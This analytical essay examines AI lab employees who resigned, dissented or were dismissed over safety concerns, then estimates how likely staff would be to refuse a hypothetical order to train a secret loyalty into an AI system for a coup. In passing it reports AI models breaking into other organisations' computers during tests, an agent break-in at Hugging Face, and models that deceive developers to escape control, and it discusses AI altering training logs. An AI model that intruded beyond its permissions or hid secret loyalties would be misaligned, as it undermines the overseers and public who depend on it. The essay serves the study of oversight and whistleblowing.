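The public record contains almost no cases of AI lab employees refusing an order. Managers may have given few orders worth refusing, or the refusals may have stayed inside the companies. Timothy Schneberger's refusal at WorldCom, for example, became public only because directors investigated the fraud. Reports of illegal conduct at AI labs are nearly as rare. The best-known is a complaint that anonymous OpenAI employees sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024, alleging that the company's agreements with staff unlawfully discouraged them from going to regulators.

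### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive the following week.

The signatories defied the board, which had formal authority over the company, but they did so in support of Altman, who had been their boss and would probably be their boss again. By the end, an employee who declined to sign may have felt more exposed than one who signed. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed, although as a director he had voted to dismiss Altman. The episode is good evidence that lab employees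 can act together quickly and that a threat of mass resignation can work, but it is little help in estimating how many would refuse an order from Altman.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in spring 2024 after about two years. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose what he described as most of his family's wealth.

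This is the clearest refusal at an AI lab so far, because the company asked him to do one specific thing and he declined, knowing what he stood to lose. After journalists revealed the agreements that May, Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause about equity. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. It also released most former employees from their promises.

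Until then, a colleague who left for the same reasons as Kokotajlo but signed the agreement could not say why. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or had agreed to keep quiet.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Several signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter asked labs to give up agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed. It argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. OpenAI agreed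 in response that rigorous debate was crucial.

### Resignations in 2026

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who left his post as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team to pursue poetry, published a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he gave no specific reason for leaving but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let the company's values govern its actions.

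Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week in an essay for the New York Times. Her complaint was much more specific than Sharma's. OpenAI was considering advertisements in ChatGPT, where people had confided their medical fears and relationship problems. She argued that a business built on those confidences would have reasons to manipulate users in ways nobody could yet detect or prevent. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reported that OpenAI had previously said it was exploring sustainable ways to earn money, and that it did not respond to a request for comment. Neither Sharma nor Hitzig accused an employer of breaking the law.

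Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI systems that could improve themselves. The post had more than 100 million views within days. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first.

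Coxon was 27 and had no reported management role. He specialised in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text and images, so he was building the systems rather than checking them. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 through a residency for people new to AI, and had moved to Anthropic only four months before he resigned. The evidence from Theranos suggests that people find it easier to object when they have no past involvement to defend. Coxon would be an exception, because he had done this work for about three years.

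A former colleague described Coxon as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, and friends had not thought him especially likely to quit on ethical grounds. One of them had earlier tried and failed to talk him out of working on pretraining. At the time, Coxon assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary.

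Coxon had many ties outside his employer. After university he lived among London's rationalists, a community that prizes careful reasoning and has long worried about AI. He says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Researchers at non-profit organisations quickly spread his warning, which his critics took as proof of a coordinated campaign for regulation. But contact with that community does not by itself make people leave. Logan Graham, who was part of the same London circle, and Avital Balwit, who once visited the house where Coxon lived, both work at Anthropic. Graham now leads its work on testing models for national-security threats, and Balwit became chief of staff to its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

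Leaving cost Coxon money, though it is unclear how much. Anthropic employees had to stay for six months before any shares vested, and he left two months short of that, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He still held shares in OpenAI. Axios contrasted him with people who had left earlier, especially from Google, typically after years in the job and after their shares had vested, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. That pattern fits the research linking stock options to silence, but people who leave any company after several years usually have vested shares.

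In November, a professor at Stanford asked Coxon why he had not given up his OpenAI shares. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and said that he liked money. Days later he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The shares probably made it easier for him to leave Anthropic when he did, but that does not discredit his argument.

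Coxon's own account makes him a policy dissenter. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets and was saying in public what researchers say in private. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered Coxon at first. ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that Anthropic had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other labs, according to Mint's *Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI safety*. Amodei later said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Both companies had already paused some work over the summer, after their models broke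 into other organisations' computers during tests, so Coxon may not have caused their change of tone.

Joe Benton, who had been on Coxon's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In early October David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned with an essay in The Atlantic. He thought his colleagues able and well-meaning, but argued that a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" cannot take enough care. He wanted labs to learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of backup keep one human mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges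 nuclear-style safeguards*).

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic as a researcher in October 2024 and rose to lead an internal infrastructure team. He resigned in the late summer of 2026 and gave his reasons that November, a week after the company's shares began trading, in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He wrote that he still believed the founders were sincere and the staff altruistic. But he worried that employees who think their lab will do more good than its rivals have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises for that purpose.

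### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The case of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni is the hardest to classify. OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The three then wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies with their own account.

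Korbak said OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information but did not give details, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

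In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin suspects that OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext, because the researchers say they heard three different, weak reasons in three simultaneous meetings. But simultaneous meetings would also fit a single leak investigation, and Wiblin notes that the Wall Street Journal later reported one. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety. Theranos also accused Tyler Shultz of leaking trade secrets, but that is weak evidence against OpenAI, because AI labs have secrets they may reasonably protect. It would help to know how OpenAI treats employees who share similar material with a supplier or an investor.

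If Korbak's account is correct, his contact with METR was closer to a role report than anything the others did. What he reported, if anything, is unknown. The three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, but did not publicly accuse it of a crime. They also feared that the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

### Concern among people who stayed

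Two senior Anthropic employees publicly agreed with much of what Coxon wrote and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. He considered the risk from present models low, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*

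Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

That remark is one insider's impression, and other insiders have a different one. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, in which several lab employees complained that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks. Marks may have been thinking of senior researchers, while these employees were thinking of executives. Or executives may worry more than their staff can tell, since Coxon wrote that senior people voice fears in private that they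 tone down for the press. Even if Marks is right, rank may not be the cause. People who were already worried about AI founded Anthropic, and those who joined them early have had the most time to be promoted.

Hubinger and Marks expressed concern, but neither announced that he would stop doing any part of his work. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, so an employee who puts the chance of extinction above 10% is not dissenting much. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan was probably more awkward, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

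Their staying is consistent with their fears, because both work on making AI safer and Anthropic might replace them with less worried people if they left. Marks said that companies keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear less responsible competitors. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, Coxon said at Stanford that he was not sure he had been right to leave, since he might have had more effect by staying to do safety research, and he did not rule out going back.

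The weakness of the argument is that it has no obvious stopping point, because it justifies each new step as well as the last as long as some rival looks less responsible. Zarkesh describes Anthropic as first doubting whether to do capabilities research at all, then staying near the frontier without accelerating it, and later regarding pushing the frontier forward as desirable. This resembles the gradual slide that Ashforth and Anand describe, in which a justification develops along the way. The justification could still be true, even if it is convenient for Anthropic.

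### A letter that chief executives signed

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. They argued that society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

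An employee who signs a statement alongside her chief executive risks very little, so her signature is weak evidence of what she would do if he told her to stop objecting. An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk of signing matters. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees would want it to slow down even if they personally lost out, and the other 800 would not.

| | Letter the employer endorses | Letter that may cost signatories their jobs |
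|---|---|---|
| Signatures from the 200 | 180 (90%) | 20 (10%) |
| Signatures from the 800 | 400 (50%) | 2 (0.25%) |
| Total signatures | 580 | 22 |
| Share of signatories who belong to the 200 | 31% | 91% |

Far more employees sign the endorsed letter than would make a sacrifice. Signing the letter that requires a sacrifice is a much better sign of commitment, but 180 of the 200 committed employees don't sign it. A lab with a handful of public dissenters could therefore have many employees who privately agree with them, or hardly any.

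Anthropic alone had around 5,300 employees by the time of its share offering, so the 1,300 signatories of the July statement must have been a small minority of all lab staff. In November 2023, most OpenAI employees signed a letter within days, but that letter concerned their own boss, jobs and shares. Many lab employees may never have seen the July statement, or may have disagreed with it. When signing a letter carries no risk, it is as hard to tell why people didn't sign as why they did.

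Endorsed letters can still help employees find allies by showing which colleagues share their worries. But the allies in the Palermo experiment refused the same request that the participant received, while the July signatories agreed only that the industry should be able to slow down. Signing did not commit them to refuse any specific request.

Employees may have more influence when their employer fears losing them. Wiblin argues that labs respond to criticism because they worry that staff will conclude they work for "the bad guys". Amodei seems to believe in such pressure, since he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them (Sukheja, *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*). Coxon says that labs talk about slowing down mainly to prevent a mass exodus of staff.

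### How many stayed silent

The table lists the dissenters named above, apart from those who only signed letters.

| Person and lab | Work and rank | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Forecasting and governance researcher | Refused an exit agreement; resigned; helped to publish "A Right to Warn" |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Head of Safeguards Research | Resigned with a general warning |
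| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Researcher | Resigned over plans for advertising |
| Joe Benton, Anthropic | Member of the safety team | Left for METR; later gave a public warning |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Pretraining researcher | Resigned with a public warning |
| Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic | Leader of an infrastructure team | Resigned; later criticised the company's strategy |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | Leader of transparency work on the safety team | Resigned over the level of care |
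| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI | Safety researchers | Dismissed; dispute the company's reasons |
| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Leaders of safety research | Agreed publicly with much of Coxon's warning; stayed |

At least six of the ten people who left worked on safety, and three led a team or an area of work. Safety staff are probably a small minority at any lab, so they seem over-represented. Their job is to look for harm, as it was for Cynthia Cooper at WorldCom and Frances Haugen at Facebook. But journalists are more likely to write about a safety researcher who resigns than about an engineer who leaves for the same reason.

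A list of people who left Anthropic can wrongly suggest that newcomers are more likely to dissent, because most of the staff were recent hires. The company had only about 1,000 employees in November 2024 and later grew to 5,300. Even if all of the first 1,000 had stayed, at least 4,300 of the 5,300, or 81%, would have arrived since then. Coxon had been there for four months and Zarkesh for less than two years, yet Zarkesh was among the longest-serving fifth of the staff when he left. If dissenters were picked at random from the staff, most would also have served less than two years.

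Some of the colleagues who said nothing in public think the danger is exaggerated, while others accept that it is real but believe their lab is the best hope of avoiding it. Some object in internal meetings or talk to reporters anonymously, as Axios's sources did. Others want to leave but are waiting for their shares to vest. Only this last group resembles the colleagues who went along at Theranos, and outsiders can't tell them from the rest.

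Even a complete list of employees would not be enough to tell who resists, because it would not show which of them a manager had asked to do something they thought was wrong. Researchers could ask employees about that in an anonymous survey, along with their rank, start date, type of work and unvested shares. They could also use the survey to test Marks's remark about seniority, which would take an afternoon.

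## What the findings imply for a wrongful order at an AI lab

None of the AI lab employees who resigned in public had accused a lab of ordering them to commit a crime. Suppose a lab did give such an order. It has trained an AI system that can do much of its engineers' work, and several governments and armies are about to adopt it. The chief executive and two deputies ask a team of twelve to alter the training so that the system will secretly obey the three of them. They call the change an emergency override and say that foreign spies must not hear of it, but they intend to use it to take over the government.

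Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described secret loyalties of this kind in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who want to seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, some of whom may refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could remove that check by doing their work. Until AI can do the engineers' work too, a lab's leaders need staff to build and hide the loyalty, so employees are one of the remaining checks.

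No experiment or case history closely matches this scenario, so any prediction about the twelve is an inference from how accountants, students and civil servants behaved.

### Choosing the twelve

An employee's rank would matter mostly because the leaders would decide whom to tell about the plan. At Theranos, junior staff ran the quality-control tests, so they saw them fail. At an AI lab, the leaders would have to tell whoever runs the last stages of training and someone who can approve changes without a second reviewer. Other employees would see only parts of what was happening. An evaluator might notice that the released model behaves differently from the one she tested, or a security engineer might find a gap in the access records.

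The people who know the whole plan would therefore be fairly senior. The surveys give no good reason to think seniority would make them much more or less willing to refuse. But it would make their reports easier to believe, and more of them would know a director personally.

The leaders would probably leave out newcomers, whom they have had little time to judge. Most of Anthropic's staff arrived within the past two years, but even a lab growing that fast has far more than twelve veterans. If being new to the wrongdoing matters more than being new to the company, as the Theranos evidence suggests, a lot depends on how the leaders introduce the plan. Veterans who heard all of it at once would be as new to it as anyone. If they heard it in stages, they might first agree to build an override, then to keep it out of the documentation, and later to tell the safety team that an odd result was a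 bug. By then they would have their own earlier actions to defend, as Betty Vinson did at WorldCom. Outside evaluators should see training records partly because they would have no such actions to defend.

Hiring and departures also change who is available. A lab that advertises its concern about dangerous AI probably attracts some people who would be horrified by the plan, but some of them may already have left over earlier disagreements, as objectors did at Theranos. The leaders then choose from those who remain. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees would refuse. If the leaders rule out 75 of them for their record of objecting, and mistakenly rule out 90 of the other 900, 25 of the remaining 835 would refuse. The share falls from 10% to 3%.

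Screening that accurate would be difficult, given how little personality traits predicted in Fischer and Gollwitzer's study. Leaders looking for loyal engineers face the same problem as psychologists looking for resisters. Leaders know more about their staff than a questionnaire can show, but a mistake would harm them far more than it would harm a psychologist, because the engineer they misjudged could go to the police.

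### Money, prospects and the mission

Engineers at the leading labs can usually find another job quickly, so refusing a wrongful order would mostly cost them shares. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he refused OpenAI's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI has since dropped that policy, as The Information reported, but employees who leave still usually lose their unvested shares. A stock-market listing may make refusing easier, because employees can sell their vested shares and live on the savings, but it may also make refusing harder, because they can see every day what their unvested shares are worth.

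Money may matter less in this scenario than it did at WorldCom. An engineer who takes part could go to prison, and fear of legal liability may have led some of the employees in Dyck and colleagues' fraud cases to come forward. But leaders who expect to control a government can promise more than shares and threaten more than dismissal. None of the surveys of retaliation covered rewards or threats like these.

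An engineer with good job prospects who felt uneasy about the override could also leave quietly for another lab the same week, and the other eleven would carry on.

A doctor such as Adam Rosendorff belongs to a profession that can take away his licence. Software engineers have no such licence to lose, but some lab employees have friends in the AI safety community at rival labs and non-profits. These friends could tell an engineer that an order was as bad as it sounded, and many would stop speaking to her if she went along with it.

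But the leaders could appeal to the same beliefs. They might say that a rival or a foreign government will soon build a system with secret loyalties, and that the only way to prevent a tyranny is to build one first. Shaya Zarkesh worried about unselfish reasons like this. Such an argument could give people who took the job to prevent a catastrophe a stronger reason to comply than any number of shares. The twelve would also probably like the people asking them. In the experiments that Batolas and colleagues pooled, people were less willing to report someone they felt close to.

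### Legal protection

Bullock and Arnold (2025) cite the complaint in "A Right to Warn" that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts. That limit matters less here because a plot to seize a government is plainly illegal. California's general whistleblower law forbids employers from punishing someone for reporting a suspected crime to the authorities or for refusing to take part in one. An engineer would still need reasonable grounds to think a crime was under way, and might not have them after seeing only a request for an emergency override.

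In 2025 California passed SB 53, which added protection for reports about catastrophic risks from AI. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), labs may not adopt or enforce any contract or policy that stops employees from disclosing such risks. Employees can report them to the state attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over them at the company, or a colleague authorised to investigate. The list does not include journalists, so an engineer who went to a newspaper, as Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz did, would have weaker legal protection.

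The protection has gaps that matter in this scenario:

- *Who qualifies.* LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law covers only people whose employment contracts fall under California law, and protects some of them more than others. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes those it shields as employees responsible for assessing or managing AI risks. An engineer who trains models might not be one of them.
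- *Contractors and directors.* Early drafts included contractors, board members and corporate officers, but legislators removed them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. It adds that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.
- *What counts as catastrophic.* Mondaq's *Senate Bill 53* summarises the threshold as mass casualties or more than a billion dollars in property damage. A quiet seizure of power might cause neither, at least at first.

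Legislators also required labs to report certain incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. A model that deceives everyone else on the developer's behalf fits this category less easily. An engineer would therefore do better to describe the plan as a crime than as a catastrophic risk. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the whistleblower protections are inadequate as written, but that the state could improve them through interpretation.

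Even clear protection may be hard to use. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part in the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and an engineer deciding whether to refuse an order would know that her own case might look just as unclear.

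Congress has not yet passed a whistleblower law specifically for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in late September 2026 he tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent. It was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would protect reports of a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to public safety. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports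 that Democrats will then control both chambers, but the bill has sponsors from both parties, so it may survive the change.

Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to the office of one of its backers, quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Whether California's whistleblower provisions would survive depends on the final wording. New York's attorney general has asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure website, anonymously if they wish, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

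The European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees, and lets them go straight to an authority without complaining internally first. But it covers only reports about breaches of particular EU laws, and a coup would more obviously break a country's criminal law. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the government is consulting on whether to protect reports of more kinds of wrongdoing to deal with AI risks and abuse of authority, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026).

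### Would they know whom to tell?

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, has designed a survey with Coventry University that asks staff at six labs what would stop them speaking up and which channels they could use. AIWI has promised a report. The results may not show how common distrust is, because every question is optional, including which company the person works for, and people with a complaint may be more likely to take part.

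In interviews described in *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 campaign post, many current and former lab employees did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures, and another expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. The post also noted that five of the six companies it looked at had not published their whistleblowing policies at the time. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that when AIWI campaigned for companies to publish them, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter. More policies are now public. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* compared those of seven labs and found that they varied widely in scope, protection against retaliation and the independence of whoever reviews a complaint.

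The twelve would most need an independent way to report the order. In six cases with named whistleblowers, AIWI found that each person tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed each time. Cases where nothing changed are less likely to become known. Telling a manager first is sensible when the manager may not know about the problem, but in this scenario it could warn the plotters, giving them time to destroy the evidence and dismiss the engineer for some other reason.

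*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It concludes that a government office for AI whistleblowers would work better if it paid rewards, protected people from retaliation and accepted anonymous reports. The cases can't show how much each measure would help, because there was no comparison group of people who stayed silent. Anonymity would also be hard to preserve in a team of twelve, since the leaders would know whom they had told about the order.

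### The chance of at least one refusal

Suppose each of the twelve has a 10% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all twelve go along is then 0.9¹², or about 28%, so the chance that at least one refuses is about 72%. If the leaders have screened the team and each person's chance of refusing is 3%, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%.

Both probabilities are invented. They are lower than the 21% of students who refused alone in Palermo, because those students had almost nothing to lose.

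Even if someone refuses, people outside the lab may not hear of the plan, because those who refuse often do nothing more. If only a quarter of the engineers who refused also told an outsider, each engineer would have a 2.5% chance of doing both. The chance of at least one report would then be 26%, compared with a 72% chance of at least one refusal.

The calculation also assumes that the twelve decide independently, which they would not. The same leaders chose them, told them the same story and pay them in the same shares. If the story convinces one engineer, it will probably convince the others, and each can see that the rest are still at their desks. To see how much this matters, imagine that leaders are good at choosing loyal teams half the time. In those teams nobody would refuse. In the other half, each person would refuse with a probability of 20%. The average is still 10%, but the chances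 change:

| | Everyone decides independently, at 10% | Half of teams at 20%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of refusals | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chance of at least one refusal | 72% | 47% |
| Chance of at least four refusals | 3% | 10% |

When employees tend to make the same decision, a wrongful plan is more likely to meet no resistance, but also more likely to meet a lot of it. The leaders therefore benefit from a team whose members think alike if one report to the police would end the plan. But such a team is more dangerous to them if they could replace one or two people who refuse, but not four.

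Allies could also produce a wave of refusals, as they did in Palermo. The leaders could make this less likely by approaching each engineer privately and saying that everyone else had agreed. Asking to discuss the order with the whole team would therefore be useful, even if the engineer who asked had not yet decided whether to comply.

### Replacing the people who refuse

A lab could get around a refusal by giving the work to someone else, as WorldCom's headquarters did, or to an AI system. The 72% chance of stopping the plan assumes that the leaders need all twelve people. If they need only six because AI can do the rest, stopping the plan would take at least seven refusals. If each person decides independently and has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance of that is about one in 20,000.

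As AI takes over more of the work, refusing to do it becomes a weaker check, even if employees are as brave as before. Reporting the plan is less affected, because an engineer whom the leaders can easily replace still knows what they asked her to do. But the leaders may respond by telling fewer people. If an AI system can do the training and alter the logs, three leaders might need to confide in only one engineer, or none.

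The AI systems might refuse, too. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If this worked under pressure, it would restore part of the old check. But a thousand copies of one model, unlike a thousand employees, are likely to respond to the same request in much the same way. People with access to the training could also try to produce a version that doesn't object, an option Scott Sullivan didn't have with his accountants. The lab would need people outside its leaders' control to check which version was running.

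### How much the leaders have to fear

The best reason for optimism is that leaders must decide whether to give the order before they know who will refuse. Even with a carefully screened team of 12, each with a 3% chance of refusing, they would face a 31% chance of at least one refusal, and they could go to prison if the police learned of it. A cautious leader might therefore never give the order. Employees would then have acted as a check without anyone refusing, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

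People also report serious wrongs more often than minor ones, and helping to overthrow a government is much harder to excuse than releasing reserves early. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff organised within days, though to bring their chief executive back. If a lab's employees organised as quickly against its leaders, the lab would struggle to keep anything secret.

However, the leaders need not reveal the crime when they first ask. They could begin with the override, which has an innocent explanation, and see who objects. Anyone who objected could move to another project without learning what the override was for, and would have nothing to report except an argument about engineering. Only those who agreed would hear the next part. Each step would screen people far better than any personality questionnaire, because the leaders would see what people actually do. The calculation for twelve people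 is based on one clear order, so it would be too optimistic for such a plan.

Reporting the plot would be harder still if the leaders had partners in government, because an engineer who went to a federal agency could be telling someone involved. In California, she could instead go to the state attorney general, who has no obvious reason to help a lab take over the federal government.
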